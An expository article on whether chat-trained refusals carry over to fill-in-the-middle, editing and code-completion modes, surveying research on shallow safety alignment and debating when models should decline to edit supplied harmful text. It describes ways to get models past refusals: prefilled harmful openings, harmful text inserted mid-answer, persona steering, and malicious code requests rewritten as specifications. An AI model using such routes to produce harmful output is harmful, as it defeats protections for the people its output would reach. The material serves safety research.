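# Safety of infilling, editing and fill-in-the-middle modes of language models

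## How language models fill gaps, edit text and complete code

A large language model produces text by predicting it, piece by piece, from the text it already has. Most people use these models in chat, where they type a request and the model writes an answer. The same models can also fill a gap in a document, polish or translate a user's draft, and complete code at the cursor in a programmer's editor. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mostly with examples from chat, so the safety of these other modes depends on how far the refusals carry over to them, which in turn depends on how each mode works.

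### Next-token prediction

Models handle text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, describe the core of training as next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, the model learns to predict the one that follows. For a text of n tokens, the model's probability for the whole text is a product of such predictions:

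P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token n | tokens 1 to n−1)

Training adjusts the model to assign higher probability to real documents. To generate text, the software picks a token from the model's prediction, adds it to the end, and repeats. GitHub (2023), whose Copilot tool suggests code to programmers as they type, describes a language model as "at its core, just a document completion model".

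A model with only this training is called a base model. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions, because web pages contain both question-and-answer threads and lists of questions.

### Instruction tuning, chat templates and refusals

An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on pairs of instructions and responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early and influential method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of good answers. Then they collected human rankings of the model's outputs and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for the kind of answer people ranked higher. People preferred the outputs of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and toxic output fell.

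The tuned model still continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* points out. The chat template makes that sequence a conversation by dividing it into turns with a fixed set of markers. In the common layout that PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* documents, each turn opens with a marker and the name of a role (system, user or assistant) and closes with another marker. When a person sends a message, the software wraps it in the user's markers, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model continue from there. Templates differ between models, and Hugging Face notes that even two chat models with the same base model can use different ones.

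Refusal training uses the same methods. In its simplest form, a developer writes a harmful request in the user's turn and a short refusal in the assistant's turn, and trains the model on many such pairs. Each pair makes refusing words more likely directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn when a harmful request comes before it. In the version with rewards, the model produces several answers, and the refusal scores higher than the answer that complies. Developers mix in harmless requests with helpful answers because a model trained only to refuse will also refuse ordinary questions.

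In both versions, a person makes a request and the model has its own turn, in which it can answer or decline. When the model fills in text in the middle of a document, there is no request and no separate turn for declining.

### Fill-in-the-middle

Left-to-right prediction is poorly suited to filling gaps. A programmer's cursor usually sits inside a file, with code above and below it, but a plain left-to-right model can use only the code above. According to GitHub (2023), Copilot's prompts left out everything after the cursor until the company adopted fill-in-the-middle.

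The format comes from Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, a paper from OpenAI. Their method keeps the model's design and rearranges its training data so that the missing part comes after the text from both sides. Bavarian and colleagues credit several earlier projects with the idea of moving the gap to the end, including a 2020 paper by Donahue, Lee and Liang and the InCoder model of 2022. Their own contribution was to show at scale that the method does almost no harm to ordinary left-to-right generation, and to work out settings that later coding models adopted.

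A five-line function that computes an average shows the steps:

```
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

For training, the software does the following.

1. It cuts the document at two random points. Suppose the cuts fall after the second line and after the fourth. The first two lines are then the prefix, the loop is the middle, and the last line is the suffix.
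2. It puts a special token in front of each part, to mark which part it is.
3. It moves the middle to the end.
4. It adds an end marker after the middle.

With the markers written out in words, the model trains on this:

```
(prefix marker)
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
(suffix marker)
    return total / len(numbers)
(middle marker)
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
(end marker)
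```

Training is then ordinary next-token prediction. The line that divides `total` by the length of the list now comes before the loop in the training sequence, so the model can learn that the missing lines must add the numbers up. In the notation above, the model learns P(middle | prefix, suffix), whereas a left-to-right model has only P(middle | prefix). The end marker teaches the infilling model to stop where the suffix begins.

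For use, the editor builds the same sequence from the file on the programmer's screen and breaks it off after the middle marker:

```
(prefix marker)
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
(suffix marker)
    return total / len(numbers)
(middle marker)
```

The model continues, perhaps with the original loop or an equivalent such as `total += n`. When it produces the end marker, the editor inserts the new lines at the cursor. Nobody has asked a question, and the prompt has no place where a reply such as "I can't help with that" would be a natural continuation.

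The hard part of infilling is stopping at the right point. If a model fails to produce the end marker, it keeps writing, and its text no longer joins up with the suffix. Bavarian and colleagues found that this failure is common and difficult to repair afterwards, because cutting the text short does not make it connect to the suffix.

Unlike the tidy cuts in the example, the cuts Bavarian and colleagues used in training fall at random characters, often in the middle of a word, because a programmer may ask for a completion halfway through typing a name. On a test with gaps at random positions, a model trained this way solved 32.1% of the problems, while a model trained only on whole-line gaps solved 1.5%. Bavarian and colleagues also tried putting the suffix before the prefix. This did slightly better on their tests, and it saves computation while someone types because the model doesn't have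 to process the suffix again when characters are added to the prefix.

Models need far less training to learn infilling from the start than to acquire it afterwards, and this finding has the most consequences for later practice. Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without the rearranged documents. Models that saw half their documents in rearranged form were just as good at ordinary left-to-right text, and in a further experiment, raising the share to 90% did no harm. Of 16 attempts to add infilling to a finished model, only one caught up with a model that had learned it from the start, and that attempt needed additional training data equal to half the original amount. Developers therefore have good reason to teach infilling early, before any instruction tuning or refusal training.

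### Why autocomplete has relied on base models

The infilling format and the chat template require the prompt to end differently. An infilling prompt must end with the middle marker, so that the next token is the first token of the missing text. A chat prompt must end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If a chat service wraps an infilling prompt in its template, the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's come between the middle marker and the text that should follow it, a sequence that never appeared in infilling training. *From Completion to Editing* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict that rules out using the standard format directly in a chat model. Developers who want a chat model to fill a gap usually describe the gap in plain language instead.

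Results are usually worse that way, though the gap varies. On CrossCodeEval, a test of completions that draw on other files in a project, Zhang and colleagues found that the base version of DeepSeek-V3 reproduced the missing code exactly in 61.9% of cases. The chat version did so in 39.0% with the best of three plain-language prompts. In *From Output to Evaluation*, Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025) gave the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python functions with one line missing, and its raw output was right 47.1% of the time. After fine-tuning on about a million infilling examples written as instructions, the same model reached 91.6%.

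Instruction tuning can also damage infilling ability itself. Chang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven coding models, prompting both with the native infilling markers and without a chat template. Scores fell after instruction tuning in 18 of 21 comparisons. The largest DeepSeek-Coder model dropped from 64.3% to 11.0% on SAFIM, a test with missing blocks, conditions and function calls in four programming languages. The results for the two smaller DeepSeek models on a test of single missing lines are less certain, because the paper's overall scores fall steeply after tuning while its problem-by-problem counts show the tuned versions solving more problems. The SAFIM results do not have this inconsistency.

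Chat prompting does not always do worse. In preliminary runs for *SynConfRoute* (2026), a study of small completion models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B completed single lines better through a chat prompt (64.7%) than in its own infilling mode (55.2%). Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with plain-language prompts, and it matched 57.5% of the missing code on CrossCodeEval, level with the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A capable enough chat model can evidently fill gaps well, and the fine-tuning result from Ahmad and colleagues suggests that much of the weakness of smaller chat models comes from too little training on the task.

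A code completion also has to arrive before the programmer types the next character, and *Improving FIM Code Completions via Context & Curriculum Based Learning* (2024) puts the limit at 500 milliseconds. This favours small models that start writing code immediately.

For these reasons, many autocomplete tools have run on base models or closely related models. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, describe the models behind code completion as mainly pretrained infilling models, which treat a programmer's comment as background even when it is an instruction. The usual format has no section for a request, so they added a fourth marked section to hold the instruction. This raised the share of correct completions on one test from 87.8% to 94.7%.

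Copilot's completion model has had more training than a base model. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that general chat models misplace code relative to the cursor, repeat the code before it and overwrite the code after it. GitHub therefore fine-tuned its own model for infilling, then used reinforcement learning to reward quality, relevance and helpfulness. None of these three criteria, as GitHub defines them, concerns harmful content, so further training need not include training to refuse. The criteria don't show whether GitHub also runs filters around the model.

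Developers have been moving infilling into chat. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways to do this in training before instruction tuning. One places the infilling markers inside the chat format. The other has the model write its completion as an edit, and it worked better for the same amount of training. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026), the user's turn contains a Python file with one function body blanked out, and the assistant's turn contains reasoning followed by the missing code. A model may therefore be asked to fill a gap inside or outside a conversation, and anyone judging the safety of infilling needs to know which.

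### Formats for editing existing text

Unlike infilling, editing changes text that already exists. In the simplest format, the user pastes a paragraph into a chat and asks the model to shorten, translate or polish it. In these transformation tasks, the model replies in its own turn with a complete new version, and most of the content comes from the user.

Repeating a whole file to change one line is slow and costly, so coding tools use more compact formats. A diff lists the lines to remove and add, and its standard form locates them by line number. Zhang and colleagues note that models often get these numbers wrong. Search-and-replace blocks avoid the problem by quoting the old text. To make the averaging function safe for an empty list, the search part would quote `return total / len(numbers)` and the replace part would give `return total / len(numbers) if numbers else 0`. The tool finds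 the quoted line and swaps in the new one. Zhang and colleagues also use this format to fill gaps, partly for safety, because it lets them use a chat model with refusal training instead of a base model.

*Edit formats*, from the documentation of the open-source coding assistant Aider, lists search-and-replace blocks, a simplified diff, and a format in which the model returns the entire file. The best format depends on the model, and Aider picks a default for each common model.

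Coding agents are models that carry out a task over many steps using software tools. They make edits through tool calls, which are structured messages that a program reads and acts on. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* gives the Claude models commands to view a file, replace an exact string in it, insert text at a given line, and create a file with given contents. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* lets a model create, update or delete files using diffs. The conversation and its template are still in place, but the text the model writes is in a field of the tool call, and the user may see only a short summary of the change.

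Some tools suggest edits without being asked. Copilot's next edit suggestions predict a programmer's next change from the code already written. After programmers complained that the model made suggestions too often, GitHub trained it partly on cases where it should suggest nothing. This taught the model to withhold unhelpful or distracting suggestions, which is different from withholding harmful ones.

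These formats are all for models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models can fill positions in any order, so they don't need rearranged documents to infill.

### One harmful aim in four forms

Suppose someone wants an e-mail that poses as a message from the recipient's bank to obtain a password. Each row of the table has this same aim, and the harm is the same if the model produces a usable text.

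| Form | What the model receives | What the model writes | Does ordinary refusal training cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A request in chat for such an e-mail | An answer | Yes |
| Gap | The start and end of the e-mail, with the body missing | The body | No, if the prompt uses infilling markers |
| Draft to polish | A rough version of the e-mail and a request to improve the wording | A better version | Only in part |
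| String in a program | Code that sends e-mails, with the message text still empty | The text between the quotation marks | No, if the code is completed at the cursor |

Only the question has the form that ordinary refusal training uses, in which the user states a harmful aim in their turn and the model can decline at the start of its own.

The draft arrives through the same chat template as any other request, so a refusal would appear in its usual place. The request is, on its face, for better wording, but the deception is in the pasted text, so the model has to judge that text as well as the instruction. How well it does this depends on whether the developer's training pairs included harmful drafts along with harmful questions.

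Whether a model refuses to fill a gap in an e-mail or complete a string in code depends partly on how the request reaches it. A base model in an autocomplete tool has had no refusal training, so when given half an e-mail, it will most likely write the other half. An instruction-tuned model has learned to refuse, but from sequences that look quite different from a prompt with infilling markers. A coding agent given the same task in chat does have separate user and assistant turns, but the user may have asked only for a working mail program, in which the e-mail is one string among several files.

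## Why a refusal learned in chat may not carry over

A model that refuses in chat to write a fake e-mail from a bank may still write one when it fills a gap or polishes a draft. This has five plausible causes, and several can apply to the same product. They call for different remedies because a base model lacks refusal training altogether, while an instruction-tuned model may lack it only for one format. The table gives an observation that would support each cause and one that would weigh against it.

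| Candidate cause | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never had refusal training | The base model completes a harmful text, and the instruction-tuned version declines the identical prompt | Both versions complete it |
| The format lies outside the refusal training data | The tuned model declines once the same text arrives in its chat template | It complies inside the template too |
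| The output has no natural place for a refusal | Refusals rise when the tool also accepts a message or an empty answer | Refusals stay rare even then |
| Refusals depend on the first words of an answer | The model refuses when it chooses its own opening and complies when the opening is already fixed | It breaks off partway through a harmful text |
| The model judges the task and not the content | It refuses a plain question but does the same harmful work as editing or programming | It refuses equally often however the task is described |

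### Models without refusal training

Autocomplete tools that run on base models may fail to refuse simply because those models had no refusal training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models and their safety-trained versions. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the safety-trained version to 0%. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

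Base models nevertheless contain much of the information that refusal relies on. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers average these numbers over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is called a direction, and researchers can measure how far along it any new request lies. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that the direction that controls refusal in chat models also separates harmful from harmless requests in the base versions of the four models they compared. This suggests that safety training repurposes a representation that base models already have.

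A base model's response to a harmful request also depends heavily on how the response begins. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first tokens of the base model Olmo-3-7B's answers to 200 unsafe requests. Two openings that differed only in punctuation and spacing led to harmful answers in 42.4% and 0.2% of cases.

Developers can also teach safety before instruction tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models whose pretraining included reflections on safety. On a test of harmful completions, the attack success rate fell from 9.89% for an ordinary base model to 1.01% for the best of these models. A product built on a base model is therefore not necessarily unsafe, although there is little reason to be confident that an ordinary base model is safe.

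Of the five causes, all but missing refusal training can explain why an instruction-tuned model would complete a text that it refuses to write in chat.

### A format outside the refusal training data

What models learn from refusal training appears to depend partly on the markers of the chat template. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that the safety decisions of various aligned models rely too much on information gathered at the template tokens between the user's instruction and the answer. They call this template-anchored safety alignment. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that further training weakened the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat with all five prompt templates compared, but that chat templates were generally safer than plain-text ones.

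The marker that opens the assistant's turn seems especially important. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes reinserting it while a model is partway through an answer. The model's internal state at the reinserted marker clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer as the answer got longer. The state at the last ordinary token did not separate them well. The model evidently had the information it needed to refuse, but could use it mainly at the marker, which infilling prompts lack.

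A coding model may have been trained on billions of tokens arranged around infilling markers, and the correct continuation was always the missing text. If refusal training never uses these markers, the model has thoroughly learned to fill in the missing text in this format and has been trained on no examples of refusing to.

Changing the format of a request can affect safety even when the chat template is in place. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) compares harmful inputs that have the same meaning but different structures, such as a single turn or several turns, and finds different safety outcomes. Putting a gap-filling task into chat may therefore restore some refusals but not all.

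### No natural place for a refusal

If an infilling model wrote a refusal after the middle marker, the editor would insert it into the user's file. A refusal written in the tool-call field for new file contents would also end up in the file. Training for infilling and editing rewards text that fits its surroundings, and a refusal does not fit.

The format still leaves ways to decline. An infilling model can produce its end marker immediately, leaving the gap empty. A coding agent can skip the tool call and explain why in its chat turn. GitHub's edit suggestions show that a model can learn to suggest nothing. If developers allowed such responses and trained models to give them, but refusals stayed rare, that would point to a cause other than the format.

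### Refusals concentrated in the first words

Most of the evidence concerns whether refusal training changes much beyond the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues tested this by comparing an aligned model with its base model, token by token.

Let x be a harmful instruction and y a harmful answer to it. At position k, both models receive x and the first k − 1 tokens of y, and each gives a probability to every token v that could come next. The per-token divergence is

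D(k) = Σ P_aligned(v | x, y before k) × log [P_aligned(v | x, y before k) / P_base(v | x, y before k)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as they differ.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. At the first token, the aligned model refuses with probability 0.96 and the base model with probability 0.05, so the divergence is about 2.7, using natural logarithms. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the probabilities of turning to a refusal might be 0.002 and 0.001, which gives a divergence of about 0.0004.

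Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between aligned and base models' next-token predictions on 330 pairs of harmful instructions and harmful answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of the answer than later, when the two models' predictions were similar. Qi and colleagues called this pattern shallow safety alignment, and three further results support it.

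- Refusals had stereotyped openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with one of two short phrases, and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with a single phrase.
- A refusing opening made base models look safe. When Qi and colleagues fixed the opening as "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma-7B.
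- A harmful opening had the opposite effect on aligned models. As Qi and colleagues fixed more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

Further training also undid refusals quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

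These findings concern chat answers from small models released in 2023 and 2024. The third is the most relevant to infilling because it shows what happens when a model has to continue text it did not generate. Some commercial services have let callers create the same situation by writing the start of the model's response.

A toy calculation shows how large the effect could be. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real model. Suppose a model's answer has 100 tokens. The chance that it turns to a refusal is 0.95 at the first token and 0.001 at each of the next 99, provided it has not refused already. The chance of a refusal somewhere in the answer is

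1 − 0.05 × 0.999^99 ≈ 0.95

Now suppose the surrounding text has already fixed the first token, so that the model only produces the other 99. The chance becomes

1 − 0.999^99 ≈ 0.09

The same model refuses about 95% of the time in chat but about 9% of the time when filling a gap. A chat test would measure only the higher rate. In a shorter gap, with 20 tokens to write after the fixed token, the chance of a refusal falls to about 2%. To bring the rate back to 95% over 99 tokens, the chance of refusing at each token would have to rise from 0.001 to about 0.03.

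### Why training on whole refusals mostly changes their start

Although the training examples contain complete refusals, Qi and colleagues suggested that the model learns mainly from their openings because few examples begin with harmful content and then refuse. People who write training answers don't normally write them that way. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

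Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how models learn. A base model gives high probability to words that are consistent with the text so far, a tendency they call autoregressive consistency. In their formal definition, for any small ε there is a position after which the model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

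If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss at that token is −log p, and training pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose, again for illustration, that after a harmful request the base model gives the first word of the refusal "I cannot help with that request" a probability of 0.02, and gives each later word 0.99 once the opening is in place. The push is then 0.98 at the first word and 0.01 at each later one. The later words therefore change the model little, because it already completes a refusal once one has begun.

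Lyu and colleagues prove this formally. Under autoregressive consistency, the gradient of the model's prediction at a late position, which measures how much that prediction responds to training, is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the model's scores respond to changes in its parameters. If the training steps are small enough, late predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training. The result covers both training on example refusals and direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

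The theorem relies on a stronger assumption than the measurements support. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that base models gave to each next token. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions in both kinds of answer, but only to about 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound C√(2ε) equals C, so the theorem no longer predicts any suppression. Lyu and colleagues present the measurements as support for a weaker version of their assumption. They note that many wordings can continue the same answer, so the probability of one exact token understates how predictable the answer's overall direction is. That is a fair reply, but it means the argument depends more on experiments than on the proof.

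In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues tested a prediction that goes beyond shallow alignment. If models tend to continue whatever is under way, harmful text should be able to redirect an answer at any point. They placed short harmful passages at random positions inside refusals and had the models continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it produced harmful output in more than 75% of cases, and even ten harmful tokens could be enough. A version of the Llama model with extra training to recover from harmful openings still failed in 18% to 34% of cases, depending on the length of the passage, compared with 4% to 21% when the harmful text came at the opening. The extra training therefore helps less when the harmful text appears in the middle of an answer.

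This is the closest chat equivalent to filling a harmful gap, except that the text was in the assistant's own turn and came after a request that stated the harmful aim.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found signs of the same conflict inside two chat models. Switching off some attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, made harmful answers more common, while switching off others made them less common. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, strengthening three heads of the first kind cut the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 16.0% to 4.4%, and strengthening three of the second kind raised it to 64.2%. Deng and colleagues identified the heads using one kind of attack, so the same heads may not control continuation in general.

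Training for skills other than safety can also change a model most at the start of its answers. Wang and colleagues compared base models with versions that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics, and found that their predictions differed most at the first two tokens. Starting the answer with two fixed tokens raised base Olmo-3-7B's score on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of the version with reinforcement learning. This fits a general account of how training changes models, such as autoregressive consistency, better than one specific to refusals.

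Other training can spread the effect out. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before it decides. The model diverges from its untrained version throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the difference then fades. An autocomplete tool that must respond within half a second has little time for such an assessment. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against applying findings about particular components and layers to model versions that researchers have not tested.

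### Judging the task instead of the content

When a harmful request comes as an editing or programming task, a model may fail to recognize the harm, or it may recognize the harm and comply anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that these failures are distinct. At the last token of the user's instruction, the studied models' internal states clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last template token before the answer, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. When a model accepted a harmful request, its internal state fell with those for harmful requests at the first position and with those for accepted requests at the second.

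Zhao and colleagues then altered models' internal states directly while asking them whether harmless instructions could cause harm. Pushing the states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though the same push made models refuse harmless requests. A model can therefore refuse a request without representing it as harmful, and the reverse can also happen.

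*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compares harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, with and without a fictional role for the model to play. In three model families, when role-play got the model to comply, the difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but weakened at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Reversing selected changes at those opening tokens restored refusals, which is evidence that the changes helped cause the compliance.

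The role a model takes on may also determine whether it acts on a refusal signal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) pushed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a compliant persona, and its refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at a late layer restored the refusal rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction there did not restore it. More than half of the compliant persona's outputs were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in usable harmful content.

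Models can also detect harm too late to refuse. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined models' internal states before and during the answer. It found signals of harmful content while the models were writing it, even when no such signal had appeared in response to the request, and it found the same internal structure in five model families. The late signals did not turn the answer into a refusal. They were weaker when an attack had disguised the request as code than for other attacks, which is a reason for caution about relying on late detection in programming tools.

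Part of what researchers measure as harm recognition may reflect how a request happens to end. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the last token of the instruction explained the readings along a harmfulness direction. This is less of a problem for experiments that change a model's behaviour by altering its internal states than for those that only read the states.

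The most direct evidence that the form of a task matters comes from programming. In *SpecCloak*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 104 requests for malicious code as a plain request and as an engineering specification, both with and without words that explicitly named the danger. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused.

| Model | Plain request, danger words kept | Plain request, danger words removed | Specification, danger words kept | Specification, danger words removed |
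|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 100% | 66.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.2% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.0% | 41.4% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% | 54.8% | 8.7% | 6.7% |

Removing the danger words lowered refusals, but the specifications lowered them much further, even when they contained those words. The absence of danger words therefore does not fully explain the drop in refusals. Avoiding a refusal did not always mean the attack succeeded, since 53 of Mistral's 104 answers to specifications without danger words were degenerate text.

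Using harmless programming tasks, Chen and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal representations that separates requests to produce code from requests to explain or review it. In all five models, the specifications moved harmful requests towards producing code. In a control with harmless tasks, asking for code alone moved requests the same way in every model, while changing the layout had little effect. It is plausible that a strong demand for code makes a model less likely to refuse.

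Chen and colleagues leave open whether the shift towards code causes the refusals to disappear. The experiment doesn't prove it, because a specification changes the role, length, level of detail and required output of a request all at once. They did turn refusals into other responses by altering internal states, but along a different direction from the one used to measure demand for code.

### From chat answers to gaps and edits

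The internal measurements of harm recognition and refusal all come from chat prompts, so applying them to other modes requires inference, and that inference differs from mode to mode.

An instruction-tuned model should refuse less often when filling a gap marked by infilling tokens than it does in chat. The prompt lacks both the end of an instruction, where a model could detect harm, and an assistant marker, where it could prepare a refusal. The text around the gap makes a refusal fit even less well, because it fixes how the passage begins and where it must lead. The size of the drop is unknown without a direct test, and in a base model the lack of refusal training could explain the whole failure.

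When a user asks a model to polish a draft, neither an unfamiliar format nor a fixed opening is an obvious obstacle to refusing. If the model refuses less often in this case, the more likely cause is that it focuses on improving the wording and gives too little weight to the content. An instruction to return only the finished text could reduce refusals further, as a demand for code alone may in programming.

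Coding agents combine the two problems. The agent decides whether to help when it reads the user's request, but the deceptive message can come hundreds of tokens later. By then the agent is continuing existing text, as in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, and the lower figure in the toy calculation is more relevant.

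## Deciding what the model should do in each mode

Developers must decide what safe behaviour is when a model fills a gap or edits text before they can train or test for it. A gap has no room for the short refusal that is usual in chat. Editing poses a different problem, because a user who asks the model to correct a harmful draft already has the harmful text.

### Ways to decline without a conversational turn

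A refusal sentence is a poor choice in most files. Take the program whose empty message string is meant to hold the fake bank e-mail. A model that has learned only chat refusals might fill it like this:

```
body = "I can't help with that."
```

The program still runs and sends that sentence to every recipient. Without the quotation marks, it would be a syntax error and the program would not start. In a letter it causes no error, so the user may post the letter without noticing the sentence.

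A model has five better ways to decline, each with its own costs.

- It can return nothing. The document stays intact, but the user cannot tell a refusal from a fault or from a model with no suggestion to make. After a false refusal, the user has nothing to object to. In a search-and-replace edit, an empty replacement does real damage, because the tool deletes the text it matched.
- It can insert a comment. In Python, a line that begins with # can tell the programmer that something is missing without affecting the program. JSON, a common data format, has no comments, and inside a string a comment is just more text. A comment in a letter is part of the letter, unless the tool lets the model write in the margin.
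- It can complete only the harmless part. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes people of one race. The model writes the advertisement without the exclusion and explains in its reply that it left this out. In a gap, the model has nowhere to put the explanation, so the result may look finished when it isn't. In code, a placeholder that stops the program with a clear error is safer than a function that quietly does nothing.
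- It can write a safe alternative. The fake bank message could become a warning that banks never ask for passwords by e-mail. The user did not ask for that and may not notice the change. In a translation, a softened sentence is a mistranslation, and it could mislead a court or a moderator.
- It can send a message outside the document. A coding agent can explain itself in its chat turn, and an editor can show a notice beside the cursor. This is the clearest option for the user, but the product has to provide the channel, and a program that calls the model automatically may discard the message.

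The best general choice is to leave the document unchanged and send a short message outside it. If a tool can't show such a message, an empty completion does the least damage in autocomplete, where programmers are used to seeing no suggestion.

### The dispute over supplied text

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* that a model should stop when a user asks it to translate a text it would refuse to write. They call a task harmless, as with translating or summarising, if its purpose complies with usage policies regardless of the text the user supplies. They define in-content harm risk as a model's tendency to continue with such a task and produce harmful output when the supplied text is harmful. In their view, a morally conscious person who came across such material would stop at once and report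 it.

Chu and colleagues' main example is the professional translator. They say the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, the law or the profession. Translators can also face prosecution, and the paper cites a man convicted of supporting al-Qaeda whose activities included translating extremist books and videos for a website. The paper also points out that if a model produces a French version of an English text about ways to bully people, the text can do harm among French speakers who could not have used the original.

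OpenAI takes the opposite view in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, reasoning that if the user already has a text, the "incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal". Other software can already translate, format and check spelling. Transforming harmful text also has legitimate uses, such as moderating and labelling content. The same argument applies to other people who handle harmful text they did not write. A model that stops at the first harmful sentence could not help a journalist who needs a translation of an extremist leaflet, a researcher who needs a summary of a thousand hateful posts, or a victim of threats who needs a version that the local police can read.

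The translators' code supports less than Chu and colleagues conclude from it. As they describe it, the code's criterion is harm to the public interest, so a translator has to consider what the translation is for. Court interpreters, for example, translate threats and confessions faithfully because a fair trial depends on it. A human translator can usually find out who the client is, while a model often has only the text, which doesn't show whether the client is a moderator or a propagandist. That uncertainty is a good reason to refuse when the possible harm is extreme, but a weak one for most hateful or violent text, because refusing would also turn away everyone with a legitimate need.

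What the model should do also depends on what counts as harmful. Chu and colleagues built their 1,357 test texts around ten categories from OpenAI's moderation system, including graphic violence and intent to self-harm. The texts were a model's answers to harmful questions, but a rule against processing anything in these categories would also block texts such as a graphic account of violence that could be a witness statement, or a message about self-harm that a crisis worker urgently needs to understand. OpenAI's Model Spec classes extreme gore as sensitive content, which a model may translate when the user supplies it. Translation produced harmful output for about half the test texts on average, so the test counts as failures some behaviour that OpenAI asks for.

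OpenAI's reasoning also has a weakness, because it rests on the idea that the danger lies in the user having the text. That is right for a recipe, but fraud, threats and propaganda harm the people who receive them, and editing can turn a user's clumsy draft into an effective one. Unlike a spell-checker, a model can make a threat more frightening.

### When an edit adds real ability

A user might have instructions for making a poison that contain several misplaced commas and one wrong quantity. Moving the commas would give the user almost no help, but correcting the quantity would make the failed instructions work, which the user may have been unable to do alone. A model that simply stops at harmful content would treat the two requests alike. Under OpenAI's argument about incremental risk, the model can distinguish them, as long as it compares the text before and after the edit.

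A similar distinction applies to abuse. Fixing the punctuation of a cruel message to a former partner adds little harm, but making the message more persuasive or tailoring it to the recipient's fears makes it more harmful.

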